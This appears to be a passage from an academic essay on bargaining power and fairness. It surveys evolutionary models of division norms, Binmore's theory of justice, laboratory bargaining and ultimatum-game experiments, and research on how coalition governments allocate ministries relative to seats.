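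Nobody in these runs had to be prejudiced or use force. A light person might remember that 9 of the last 20 dark opponents demanded 70. Against those opponents, asking for 50 would succeed at most 11 times out of 20, for an average of at most 27.5 units, whereas asking for 30 would always succeed. Giving way therefore makes sense for each light person individually, and it leads dark people to keep demanding 70.

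Equal splits are still harder to dislodge than unequal ones. It takes nine aggressive demands out of 20 to make someone abandon an equal split, but a dark person should stop demanding 70 once six of the last 20 light people have asked for 50. Yet Axtell and colleagues found that changes from an unequal norm to an equal one were too rare to study systematically, even with only ten people in each group. An unequal norm may therefore last longer than the society that has it, even if it would eventually disappear.

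In these simulations, chance determines which group gets more. Real groups often differ in what they would get without a deal. In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2017), Bruner and O'Connor examine how such differences might affect the way academics divide the work and credit for joint projects. They find that the weaker partner can lose out when the other has a higher baseline of success, less to lose from a failed collaboration or better rewards from working alone. A group can also be at a disadvantage simply because it is small.

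A better fallback for one side moves the convention away from equal shares. Suppose, in the landlord example, that a landlord gets 20 units when the demands conflict, while a tenant still gets nothing. At 50/50, the landlord now risks only 30 units by holding firm, while the tenant risks 50, so the tenant gives way first. The hardest division to dislodge becomes 60/40, where each side stands to lose 40. The two sides again gain equally over their fallbacks, and the landlord keeps the initial 20-unit advantage.

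### Choosing rules before knowing who will benefit

People who must choose a rule before they know their own position can have a selfish reason to protect whoever ends up worst off. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent*. A constitution may last for generations, so the people choosing it can't tell whether a given voting rule will help or hurt them. Each has reason to pick a rule that works tolerably well from any position, and Buchanan and Tullock thought this uncertainty could be enough to produce unanimous agreement.

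Take two regions that are forming a federation. One of them has oil worth 100 units a year, but no survey has yet shown which. They can divide the revenue equally, or they can give 80 units to the region with the oil and 20 to the other. Each region has an even chance of having the oil, so it can expect an average of 50 units under either rule. If the regions are cautious and value money by its square root, the comparison is

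equal weights: √50 = 7.1

oil-based weights: ½ × √80 + ½ × √20 = 6.7.

Before the survey, both regions prefer equal weights. After it, the region with the oil would reject them, because its utility would be 7.1 with equal weights and √80, or 8.9, without them.

The agreement can also fail before the survey if a region thinks it has more than about a 58 percent chance of having the oil, because that region will prefer the oil-based rule. Uncertainty leads regions to accept equal weights only if they dislike risk, since a region that didn't mind risk would be indifferent between the two rules. Equal weights will last only if the region with the oil can't leave or renegotiate after the survey.

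People who write constitutions usually know a good deal about their prospects. *Constitutional Uncertainties* sets out how this affects the choice of voting rule: people who expect to disagree with proposals want a high threshold for passing them, while people who expect to agree want a low one. If the grid's council gave each country votes in proportion to its population, A would ask for a simple majority, and B and C for a threshold that A couldn't reach alone. (Rulers sometimes grant equal votes because they fear a revolt, which is a different kind of self-interest.)

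Uncertainty also leaves open who counts. Suppose the regions have 9 million and 1 million people. Cautious citizens who didn't know which region they would live in would want 90 units for the first and 10 for the second, so that everyone got the same amount. Cautious regional governments that cared about their budgets and didn't know where the oil was would want 50 units each. Neither group has any reason to provide for foreigners, because none of its members could turn out to be one.

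### Binmore's theory of fairness

The philosopher John Rawls used this kind of ignorance as a test of justice. In his *original position*, people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Binmore (2007) thinks Rawls's Kantian defence of this device is superficial, and that the device appeals to people because it resembles the fairness norms they already use. His book *Natural justice* (2005) traces those norms to food-sharing among our prehuman ancestors. A hunter who has meat today may have none tomorrow, so sharing insures people who don't know which role they will have next.

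Groups whose members meet repeatedly can sustain a vast number of arrangements, because they can punish anyone who cheats. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to select one of the efficient arrangements. A group with such a norm can avoid fighting over which to adopt.

One of his examples has a couple, Adam and Eve, choosing among ten options. Three of them matter here.

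| Option | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 28 | 26 | 54 | 728 |
| Nash | 34 | 22 | 56 | 748 |
| Utilitarian | 40 | 18 | 58 | 720 |

If two people had to choose an option before a coin toss decided who would be Adam and who would be Eve, and someone could hold them to the result, they would choose the utilitarian option. It gives each an average of 29 units, compared with 27 for the egalitarian one. John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism on similar grounds. But Binmore assumes that no outside authority can enforce a social contract. Whoever became Eve under the utilitarian option would have 18 units and a strong reason to demand another toss. Under the egalitarian option she would have almost nothing to gain from one, so he concludes that people who must police their own agreements will choose that option.

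Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects to Binmore's assumption that people care only about themselves. The assumption forces Binmore to claim that hunter-gatherers could watch one another closely enough to enforce cooperation. If they could, it is hard to see why anyone would have evolved intuitions about justice. Seabright thinks it more plausible that people also care somewhat about others, and that Binmore could add this to his theory. Another problem is that the toss is imaginary, so an Adam who knows that he is Adam needs some reason to act as if he didn't. The theory relies on habit and the disapproval of others for that reason.

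If Binmore is right about how these norms change, they can deliver only limited equality. The egalitarian option depends on the exchange rate between Adam's gains and Eve's, which Binmore thinks culture sets. Over time, he argues, the rate shifts until the option people call fair is the one plain bargaining would have produced. In the example, that happens when one of Eve's units counts for about 1.5 of Adam's, so the couple regard 34 for Adam and 22 for Eve as equal treatment.

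## Laboratory experiments on dividing money

In most laboratory bargaining experiments, a few dozen students each meet a stranger, face to face or through a computer, and have a few minutes to agree on how to divide a small sum of money. The experimenter supplies the money and sets the fallback, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Researchers can therefore change one thing at a time, such as the fallback or a voting rule, and see how the shares change. But a student who gives up 20 cents of the experimenter's money loses far less than a government that gives up part of its tax revenue, so these experiments probably overstate how equal the results would be with more at stake.

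### Two people with equal power

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's conditions with 30 pairs of undergraduates, who negotiated face to face. Ten of the pairs each had a dollar to divide and would get nothing if they failed to agree. All ten split it 50/50.

Another ten pairs had the same task, except that one person could not receive more than 60 cents. All ten again split the dollar equally, as Nash's solution predicts. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given 62.5 cents to the uncapped person and 37.5 to the other.

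The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one person and 2 cents to the other. Nash's solution would give each person 30 chips, worth 30 cents to one and 60 cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the person whose chips were worth 1 cent and 20 to the other, so each received 40 cents. They were comparing their gains in money, and Nash's theory excludes such comparisons.

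One could object that money isn't utility. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how their 1979 experiment dealt with this. Pairs bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. Someone who gets either the prize or nothing has only the chance of winning to care about, so the number of tickets measures utility whatever the person's attitude to risk.

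In one game, the two players' prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Both would get nothing without an agreement, so they had equal power, and Nash's solution gives each 50 tickets. Eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize came very close to that split, which gave the player with the larger prize about three times the expected winnings of the other. Eleven other pairs knew both prizes. On average they gave about 67 tickets to the player with the smaller prize and 33 to the other, which made their expected winnings about $0.84 and $1.23. Equal expected winnings would have required a 75/25 split, so these pairs went roughly two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected winnings.

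Players had the same power in both groups, but they could see different kinds of equality. Those who knew only the number of tickets divided them equally. Those who also knew the prizes had two equal divisions to argue about, and each player had a reason to prefer a different one.

Roth and Malouf's next experiment used chips again, with 46 pairs at computer terminals. Only 7 of the 184 games ended without agreement. When chips were worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, and both knew it, 37 of the 41 agreements that wasted nothing lay between equal chips and equal money. When players didn't know what the other's chips were worth, they agreed on about 50 chips each, even in games where one player could get up to 150 chips, the other could get at most 75, and Nash's solution was 75 for the first and 37.5 for the second. Equal numbers of chips were still the obvious thing to agree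 on.

Nydegger and Owen's pairs all agreed on exactly equal payments, while the payments in Roth and Malouf's experiment varied a good deal. Roth and Malouf suggest that bargaining face to face may explain the difference. Their own players were anonymous, and a monitor intercepted any message that revealed who they were. Diplomats know each other well, but most of the people who gain or lose from a treaty never meet.

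People in these experiments also stopped insisting on equality when it would have wasted money. In one game, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither limit depended on what the other received. An equal agreement would have given each player 30 and left 30 tickets unused. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one chose 30 and 30.

### Better fallbacks and earned rights

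In *The Coase Theorem* (1982), Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested how far people exploit a much better fallback. A coin toss made one of two people the controller, who could take $12 and leave the other with nothing. If the two cooperated, they could share $14. Splitting the $2 gain equally would have given the controller $13 and the other person $1. But the pairs typically agreed to take $7 each, so the controller accepted $5 less than they could have taken without an agreement.

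Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that people felt a coin toss gave them no right to the money. In a later experiment, published in 1985, people had to win a simple game to become the controller, and the experimenters told some controllers that they had earned the position. Many more of them kept most of the money. Their fallback was no better than before, but the difference was that both people could now regard it as deserved.

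Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich studied smaller changes in fallbacks in *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013). When two people who don't mind risk divide a fixed sum, Nash's solution gives a player half a unit more for every extra unit of their own fallback and half a unit less for every extra unit of their opponent's. Shares moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. The same was true when they made the sum four times as large, though it was still modest.

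Among the three countries sharing a power grid, B has a fallback of 30 units because it built the power stations that produce them. That advantage looks more like one won in a game than one won in a coin toss, so we should be wary of using the 7/7 splits to predict that B would forgo it. States that owe their position to geography or conquest also tend to describe it as earned.

Equality can also conflict with getting the most out of an agreement. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* gives the example of two siblings who inherit two objects that can't be divided. Both want the same one, and neither has the cash to compensate the other. They can take one object each or sell both and share the proceeds equally. Suppose the better object is worth 100 to whoever gets it and the other is worth 60. If a sale would bring in only 100, selling would leave both siblings worse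 off, because each would get 50. If it would bring in 140, each would get 70, so the sibling who would otherwise have taken the worse object would gain 10 and the other would lose 30.

Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen let people bargain over choices of this kind. Pairs avoided equal outcomes when another outcome was better for both. Many also passed over an equal outcome that was efficient, meaning that no other outcome was better for both, and chose an unequal one with a larger total. They did so more often when the unequal outcome gave one person a bigger gain, even though this increased the inequality. So people want equal shares but also want to make the most money, and in these experiments they often gave up equality for a larger total.

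When bargainers have produced the money themselves, many think it should go to whoever produced it. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) summarises an experiment that Baranski published in 2016, in which 80 people took part in groups of five. Each had $4 and chose how much to invest. The experimenter doubled the group's total investment, and the group then divided the money by majority vote. Groups commonly paid members in proportion to their investment, although no rule required this and any three members could have voted to share everything among themselves.

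### Majority votes

Under majority rule, the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that the proposer will buy just enough votes to win and leave everyone else with nothing.

Baranski and Morton collected the data from published experiments on this model up to 2018. Their main analysis covers 6,580 proposals from experiments in which members had equal real power and equal fallbacks. The observed figures in the table are averages for opening proposals in people's sixth to tenth games, when they had some experience. "Talk" means that members could exchange written messages before a proposal.

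| Group and cost of a failed vote | Equal share | Predicted share for proposer | Observed, no talk | Observed, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, no cost | 33% | 67% | 52% | 61% |
| 3 people, half the money lost | 33% | 83% | 50% | not tested |
| 5 people, no cost | 20% | 60% | 40% | not tested |
| 5 people, a fifth of the money lost | 20% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| 7 people, half the money lost | 14% | 79% | 26% | not tested |

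Proposers asked for much more than an equal share, but less than they could have had according to the model. When a failed vote costs nothing, the model predicts that the proposer in a group of three will get 2 times an equal share, and the observed figure was about 1.6 times. In groups of five, the prediction was 3 times an equal share and the observed figure was 2 times. The figure for groups of seven is weak evidence because it comes from a single experiment with 28 people.

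Proposers asked for about half the money whether or not waiting would halve it. The model predicts that in groups of three, the proposer's share should rise from 67 to 83 percent when waiting halves the money, because members who stand to lose that much should accept a worse offer. Group size had a weak effect. When the model implied that proposers should give away 10 percent more, they gave away about 1.4 percent more.

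The model does better at predicting that people will be left out. Baranski and Morton counted a person as included if they were offered at least 5 percent of the money. By that measure, 62 percent of proposals included exactly the number of people needed to win. Each of those proposals would have left one person in a group of three, or two in a group of five, with little or nothing. Such proposals became more common as players gained experience. Groups accepted 85 percent of proposals in the first round, so the people left out seldom stopped a deal.

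Both this result and the equal splits between pairs come largely from students dividing small sums with strangers, so the voting rule seems to explain the difference better than anything about the people. An equal split is the easy choice when everyone must agree, but a proposer who doesn't need everyone's agreement can be quite fair to one partner at the expense of a third person.

Talking made proposals less equal, raising the proposer's average share from 52 to 61 percent in groups of three and from 42 to 56 percent in groups of five. This may be because voters used their messages to ask for others to be left out, as Baranski and Morton report in their summary of one experiment with 126 people. Voters who want a place in the winning group have to bid against each other by offering the proposer a better deal.

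One reason proposers didn't ask for more may be fear of revenge, which the Baron-Ferejohn model leaves out. Baranski and Morton found that people who had rejected a proposal later punished the person who made it and, to some extent, those who had voted for it. A greedy proposer therefore risked being left out of the next coalition. The figures support both of the ways Baranski and Morton described their results. In their 2020 working paper, they concluded that the model was a poor guide to the proposer's share. In the published version, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (2021), they emphasised that the results had the predicted direction and that experience and talk moved them closer to the prediction.

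Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli asked in 2005 whether votes on paper or the ability to form a majority determined people's shares. If three members have 45, 45 and 10 votes, any two of them have a majority, so all three have the same real power. Fréchette and colleagues had 108 people bargain in groups of three, with numbers of votes that differed but left real power equal in this way. They concluded that the Baron-Ferejohn model explained the results better than Gamson's Law, which would have given shares in proportion to votes. (Gamson's Law comes from research on real coalition governments, and the results there are very different.)

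In Baranski and Morton's pooled data, people with more votes still asked for more money, although they had no more power. The effect shrank with experience, but at the observed rate it would have taken about 21 games to disappear. In groups of three, people with less than a third of the votes proposed leaving someone out in 71 percent of their proposals, compared with 82 percent for people with more than a third.

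In theory, a veto has a much larger effect. Suppose three people divide money by majority vote, and one of them can veto any proposal. Each has an equal chance of proposing, and the money shrinks by 5 percent after each failed vote. The two members without a veto must compete to be included in a deal with the veto holder. In this model, the veto holder gets 92 percent when proposing and 84 percent on average. Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter ran games of this kind with 150 people in 2010. According to Baranski and Morton's summary, veto holders got larger shares than other proposers but did not fully exploit their power, and agreements took longer. Michalis Drouvelis, Maria Montero and Martin Sefton ran an experiment with 160 people in which adding a member removed the strongest member's veto. The other members did better as a result, even though one more person shared the money.

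A better fallback can help or hurt a negotiator, depending on the voting rule. Luis Miller, Montero and Christoph Vanberg (2018) ran an experiment with 240 people in groups of three, whose members had different fallbacks. When everyone had to agree, proposers offered more to members with better fallbacks, as the two-person models predict. Under majority rule, members with worse fallbacks were more likely to be part of the winning coalition, because proposers could win their votes with smaller shares.

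Requiring unanimity prevents anyone with a vote from being shut out, but it makes agreement harder. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports that opening proposals failed significantly more often under unanimity than under majority rule, and more often in large groups than in small ones. The delay cost the participants money. If everyone in the world took part in a negotiation and each person had a veto, they would presumably never reach an agreement.

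### A third person with no say

Unlike someone who loses a majority vote, an unrepresented party has no vote at all. The closest laboratory test of whether negotiations weight everyone equally therefore comes from experiments in which one person's money depends entirely on what two others agree.

Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced the *ultimatum game* in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, but people often reject low ones. The most common proposal is an equal split, which proposers may offer because they want to be fair or because they fear rejection.

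Güth and Eric van Damme separated these explanations in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1998) by adding a third player who had no decisions to make. They recruited 216 undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each game, a proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among all three players, giving each at least 5 points. If the responder rejected the division, all three got nothing. Players met new partners in each round.

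The experimenters varied what responders knew when they chose. Some saw the whole proposal, some saw only their own share, and some saw only the third player's share. A proposer who wanted to be fair would make much the same proposal in every case.

When responders saw the whole division, proposers in the later rounds gave them about 40 points, an equal share, gave the third player about 10, and kept about 70. When responders saw only their own share, they still received about a third, but the third player's share fell almost to the compulsory 5 points. When responders saw only the third player's share, proposers gave the responder less than the third player, often close to the minimum. Proposers gave a player more when the responder, who could reject the deal, could see that player's share.

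On the yardstick, the proposer's 70 points score 1.75, the responder's 40 score 1, and the third player's 10 score 0.25. Half of those 10 points came from the rule that everyone must get at least 5. The responder, who unlike the third player could block the deal, did fairly well, and the responder's share alone might have suggested that the proposer was counting everyone equally.

Responders did little to protect the third player. They rejected 39 of 540 proposals, and experienced responders never rejected one purely because the third player had been treated badly. The groups that rotated through the three kinds of information played 108 games of each kind. In these groups, responders rejected one proposal when they could see the whole division, three when they saw only their own share, and 18 when they saw only the third player's share. Some of those 18 proposals gave the third player very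 little, and others gave a lot. Güth and van Damme think responders used the third player's share to guess their own, taking a low share as a sign of a greedy proposer and a high one as a sign of a proposer who was only pretending to be generous.

One reason to judge the responders less harshly is that a rejection took away the third player's points as well, so it could punish a selfish proposer but could not help the neglected player. Outside the laboratory, blocking an agreement sometimes helps the outsider. If the three countries never connect their power stations because B's government objects to the extra smoke, country D has cleaner air. Someone who would not reject a division for a stranger's sake in this game might do so if it would leave the stranger better off.

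Even so, later experiments have mostly found the same thing. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, reviewing research on ultimatum games with an added passive player, reports that these players mostly receive fairly small amounts. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, raises the further difficulty that bargainers differ in how much they care about others. If one of two bargainers wants to give something to an outsider and the other doesn't, the less generous one can ask for something in return for agreeing, just as B and C profited when A wanted a filter for D's sake.

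These situations are also unusually transparent. *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) describes another game from the 1982 paper, in which one player sorts 5 black chips and 9 white ones into two piles and the other chooses a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the sorter. To the chooser, black chips are worth 2 and white ones 1. The sorter does best by separating the colours. The chooser then takes the black pile, worth 10, and leaves the sorter with 18. The chooser could have reduced the sorter's share to 10 by taking the white pile, worth 9, and giving up only 1. But theory based on selfish players predicted behaviour much better here than in the ultimatum game. Van Damme points out that people see the unfairness at once in an ultimatum game but have to calculate it here. Few people could likewise tell at a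 glance who gains from a trade agreement with several hundred pages of tariffs.

### What people judge to be fair

Other researchers have asked people with no stake in the outcome which settlement they think is best. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) had participants imagine a health department choosing among proposals that would affect three groups of equal size, with benefits such as cheaper medical visits or shorter waiting times. In one example, a proposal saves 1 dollar per visit for one group and 101 dollars for each of the other two, while another saves 51 dollars for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger total savings (203 against 153), but Nash's solution multiplies the savings and so favours the equal one (132,651 against 10,201).

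When asked to choose the best compromise, participants strongly preferred the proposals with the highest product. Moore and colleagues concentrated on cases where the proposal with the highest product isn't the one with the highest sum. These cases are fairly rare, making up less than 1 percent of possible scenarios when the benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, and about 17 percent when they could be any number from 1 to 101. In the example, the proposal with the highest product is also the most equal one, so we can't tell from a single choice like that whether someone has Nash's solution in mind or simply dislikes leaving a group with almost nothing. All three groups also started from the same position, so the experiment shows what people want from a compromise between equals and leaves open the harder question of what they want when one side has more power.

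In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) ran two studies asking outsiders which division of a fixed amount between two negotiating parties would be morally best. In one study, one party could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the other, the parties could trade with someone else. The outsiders overwhelmingly favoured the side with the stronger position, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely.

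Onlookers with nothing to gain thought that the stronger party ought to get more, which makes it harder to treat equal division as a moral view that bargaining power merely overrides. This also complicates the use of Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers as evidence, since people who would give up $5 themselves might not think that another controller was obliged to. However, the people Roberts-Gaal and colleagues surveyed lost nothing by giving this answer, and they were not the ones who would have to live on the smaller share.

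The judgments reversed when the same kind of division was a donation instead of a negotiation. People then favoured equal shares or wanted to give more to the disadvantaged party. A smaller share for someone with a weak fallback can therefore seem fair in a negotiation but unfair in a donation.

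## How coalition governments divide ministries

In most parliamentary democracies one party rarely wins a majority of seats, so several parties have to govern together. Political scientists call the party that leads the negotiations the *formateur*, and its leader usually becomes prime minister if the talks succeed. The parties have to agree on a common programme and on how many ministries each will run. They also need at least the tacit support of a majority in parliament, because a majority can bring the government down by a vote of no confidence.

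In *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961), the sociologist William Gamson proposed that people who join a coalition expect one another to demand rewards in proportion to the resources they contribute. A party's most obvious resource is its seats in parliament. *Gamson's Law* is the finding that coalition parties receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute. If three parties bring 60, 30 and 10 percent of a coalition's seats, they should get about the same shares of its ministries. Gamson stated the rule years before anyone tested it on real cabinets, so the weights weren't chosen afterwards to fit the result.

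Where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, the law also implies that a vote for one coalition party counts about as much as a vote for another. Dividing ministries in proportion to contribution is then close to weighting each of the coalition's voters equally. The two rules gave very different results for the three countries sharing a power grid, because the country with most of the generating capacity had few of the people.

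### How closely ministries follow seats

Browne and Franklin (1973), in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, ran the first systematic test, on governments in twelve West European countries and Israel. Ministries followed seats very closely, though small parties tended to get a little more than their share and large ones a little less. Warwick and Druckman (2006), in *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox*, reported the same pattern in 14 West European countries. They estimated that

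share of ministries = 0.07 + 0.79 × share of seats,

and this line accounted for 89 percent of the variation between parties. Exact proportionality would mean a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. Allowing for the fact that some ministries are worth more than others made little difference.

A straight line has a flaw, which Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, set out to correct. The shares in a cabinet must add up to 1, but the line predicts each party's share separately. With a constant of 0.07 and a slope of 0.80, the predicted shares add up to 0.94 for two parties and 1.08 for four. Martin and Vanberg compared ratios instead. In its simplest form, their model says that for any two parties A and B in the same coalition,

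ministries of A / ministries of B = (seats of A / seats of B)^b.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns b into the slope of a straight line. Ministries are proportional to seats if b is 1, and every party gets the same number regardless of size if b is 0. Between these values, a lower b means a more equal division among parties.

Martin and Vanberg estimated an average slope of 0.71 for 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 parliamentary democracies. In a coalition whose parties hold 60, 30 and 10 seats, raising each number to the power of 0.71 gives 18.3, 11.2 and 5.1. Dividing each result by their total gives the parties about 53, 32 and 15 percent of the ministries. The ratios of these percentages to the parties' shares of the coalition's seats are 0.88, 1.1 and 1.5, so a voter for the smallest party counts about 1.7 times as much as a voter for the largest. If each party got a third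 of the ministries, the smallest party's voter would count six times as much as the largest party's.

Martin and Vanberg conclude that the link between seats and ministries is weaker than researchers had thought. On their estimate, a party with 4 percent more seats gets about 3 percent more ministries, whereas the conventional figure is 5 percent more seats for 4 percent more ministries. But their conversion between the two scales is approximate, and for the coalition above, the conventional line predicts 55/31/15, almost the same as their ratio model. The correction matters more in lopsided coalitions. When two parties hold 90 and 10 percent of the seats, the conventional line predicts 79 and 15 percent of the ministries, which leaves 6 percent unassigned, while the ratio model predicts 83 and 17.

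Their more important finding is that proportionality varies from one government to another. In 2020 they had used the straight-line method on the same data and found no sign that the slope varied between governments. With ratios, 148 of the 308 governments were significantly less proportional than the conventional estimate and 17 were significantly more so. Governments in the same country also differed, so constitutions and national habits can't be the whole explanation. Gamson's Law describes the average coalition well, but individual coalitions can differ from it substantially.

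Some of the small parties' bonus is probably unavoidable, because a party can't hold a fraction of a ministry. In a cabinet of 20, the proportional share for a party with 2 percent of the coalition's seats would be 0.4 ministries, but if the party joins the cabinet it gets at least one, which is 5 percent.

### Bargaining power and entry into government

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, seats matter only because they determine which parties can form a majority together. In *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament whose parties have 43, 35, 8, 8 and 6 seats. The largest party can form a majority with any one of the next three, which can exclude it only by all joining together. The party with 35 seats therefore has the same bargaining power as a party with 8. The smallest party can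 never turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

The smallest whole numbers that describe these possibilities are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Cutler and colleagues print a 3 for the largest party, but with that weight, the next three parties together could not outvote it. Suppose the largest party leads the talks and chooses the party with 35 seats as its partner. If each party's chance of proposing matches its weight and the parties lose nothing by waiting, the largest party gets 80 percent of the ministries under the Baron-Ferejohn model and its partner gets 20 percent. Under Gamson's Law, they get 55 and 45 percent.

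Real cabinets come much closer to the proportional division, which Warwick and Druckman call a paradox in their title. In laboratory experiments, however, proposers took well over a proportional share, and voting power explained the results better than the number of votes did.

Cutler and colleagues suspected that earlier research was incomplete. Most researchers had studied only the parties in the cabinet, although a bargaining model should also predict which parties get in. Using data from 15 West European countries and Australia since 1945, Cutler and colleagues jointly estimated which parties enter the cabinet and how they divide the ministries. They then checked the results on cases they had not used for the estimates.

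Bargaining weight was a better predictor than seats of which parties entered government, but seats were a much better predictor of each member's share of the ministries. So a party with more ways to form a majority is more likely to join the government, but once inside, it gets little or nothing extra for that power. In the most fragmented parliaments, with about eight or more parties that could make or break a majority, seats were also the better predictor of entry.

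### The prime minister's party

Most of this evidence comes from the same 14 West European countries since the Second World War. Bormann, Golder and Jang, in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, warn that researchers have built theories to fit those countries and then tested them there too. They collected data on three other groups of governments and estimated how many more ministries the prime minister's party got than another party with the same share of seats.

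The last two columns of the table apply their simplest estimates to two imaginary coalitions in which the largest party provides the prime minister. The figures are percentages of the ministries, rescaled to add up to 100 before rounding.

| Governments | Coalition cabinets | Difference for prime minister's party | Seats of 60/30/10 | Seats of 40/35/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 West European countries, post-war | 344 | −2 points | 54/31/14 | 38/35/27 |
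| 57 other democracies, post-war | 476 | +6 points | 60/28/12 | 43/33/24 |
| 22 European democracies, 1919–1939 | 285 | +13 points | 58/27/15 | 46/30/24 |
| 26 Indian states | 111 | +9 points | 61/28/11 | 45/32/23 |

The evidence for the small disadvantage in post-war Western Europe is not very strong. The disadvantage lost statistical significance when Bormann and colleagues compared parties within the same country or the same cabinet, and it vanished when they added Greece, the United Kingdom and the French Fourth Republic to the sample. The advantage elsewhere held up in most of their checks, though the Indian result was weaker in some.

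A party can be favoured over another of the same size without getting more than its proportional share. Large parties usually get slightly less than their seats would justify, and outside post-war Western Europe the prime minister's bonus roughly cancels this shortfall. In the 60/30/10 coalition, the bonus brings the other post-war democracies and the Indian states closer to Gamson's Law than the 14 countries on which researchers based the law. When the coalition parties are closer in size, the same bonus gives the prime minister's party clearly more than its share.

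Seats also counted for much less in dividing ministries in the interwar governments, where the log-ratio slope was about 0.39, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 in the other three groups. The different countries in the interwar sample can't be the whole explanation, because Bormann and colleagues found an advantage of about 15 points for the prime minister's party when they looked only at interwar governments in the usual 14 countries.

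Part of the measured advantage may come from the prime minister's own post. If it counts as one ministry in a cabinet of 20, it would account for 5 of the 6 percentage points of difference in the second row. But prime ministers in post-war Western Europe also hold a post, so this doesn't explain why the difference is missing there.

These figures are also limited evidence about the advantage of making the first proposal, because researchers usually treat the prime minister's party as the formateur and so leave out every formateur that failed. After Belgium's election of 1979, forming a government took seven proposals and more than 106 days. Cutler and colleagues report that in one widely used dataset, all but one of the 250 formateurs were the eventual prime minister's party.

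The result also depends on what counts as a fair share. When Bormann and colleagues compared the prime minister's party with parties of equal voting power, instead of equal size, it had an advantage of 5 to 10 points even in post-war Western Europe. A large party's share of seats is often much bigger than its share of voting power, which depends on how many ways it can form a majority. The same allocation of ministries can therefore be less than the party's seats would justify but more than its voting power would.

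The party leading a coalition does even better in presidential systems, where voters elect the head of government separately and parliament can't remove the president by a vote of no confidence. In data from 97 countries between 1966 and 2019, the leading party had more than its proportional share of ministries in 82 percent of the yearly observations from presidential systems. The figure was 36 percent in parliamentary systems and 44 percent in semi-presidential ones, which have both an elected president and a prime minister who needs parliament's support. Presidents' parties also got an unusually large share of the most prestigious ministries, such as defence and finance.

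The difference fits what bargaining models predict about fallbacks. A prime minister has more reason than a president to satisfy the other parties, because a prime minister may lose office if the coalition collapses and a president does not. However, the countries also differ in other ways. For example, presidents can often appoint ministers from outside parliament, and some of the 97 countries were only partly democratic. Parliamentary coalitions shared ministries more proportionally where parties were well organised and had strong roots in society. Under presidents, strong parties made no clear difference.

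### Why party leaders might divide ministries by seats

Politicians may fight over a programme for months, then divide the ministries by something like a formula. Cutler and colleagues suggest that the formula is useful because the programme is so hard to agree. Forming a government after an election takes an average of 86 days in the Netherlands and 61 in Belgium, but less than three in Norway. Press reports suggest that leaders spend most of the long negotiations on policy and turn to ministries only at the end, though Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is informal.

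*Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law* (Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason 2013) treats proportional shares as a Schelling focal point that gives parties one less thing to negotiate when bargaining is complicated. If this is right, coalitions should follow the formula more closely when negotiations are more complicated. Cutler and colleagues did find smaller prediction errors in parliaments with many pivotal parties. But the average party's share is also smaller in those parliaments, so we would expect smaller errors anyway.

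Another possibility, which Martin and Vanberg argue for in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2020), is that leaders worry about how a deal will look. Supporters can easily count their party's ministers, but they find it much harder to judge who won an argument over the details of a tax reform. A leader who accepts too few ministries will look weak, so the safest course is to take a proportional share and bargain hard over things that supporters can't see. If so, unequal power would be least visible in the division of ministries.

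*The Logic of Gamson's Law* (Carroll and Cox, 2007) traces the division of ministries according to seats to deals parties make before the election. Parties that plan to govern together want each other to campaign hard, because they all need the coalition to win. Promising to share ministries according to seats encourages this, because every extra seat a party wins also earns it a larger share of the government. This explanation works best for parties that make a deal before the vote, but many coalitions form only afterwards.

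In *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, Cox (2021) questions the assumption that each party bargains as a single person. In his model, no one has a built-in advantage in the talks, and every group that could deprive the coalition of its majority has to be included, even a faction within a party. If a coalition has 55 of the 100 seats in parliament, any five of its members can deprive it of its majority. A party with 40 seats could contain eight such groups, and a party with 15 could contain three. If each group received the same amount, the parties' shares would be proportional to their seats. This resembles Kalai's result that a side made up of several people, each taking part in the bargaining separately, gets a larger bargaining weight.

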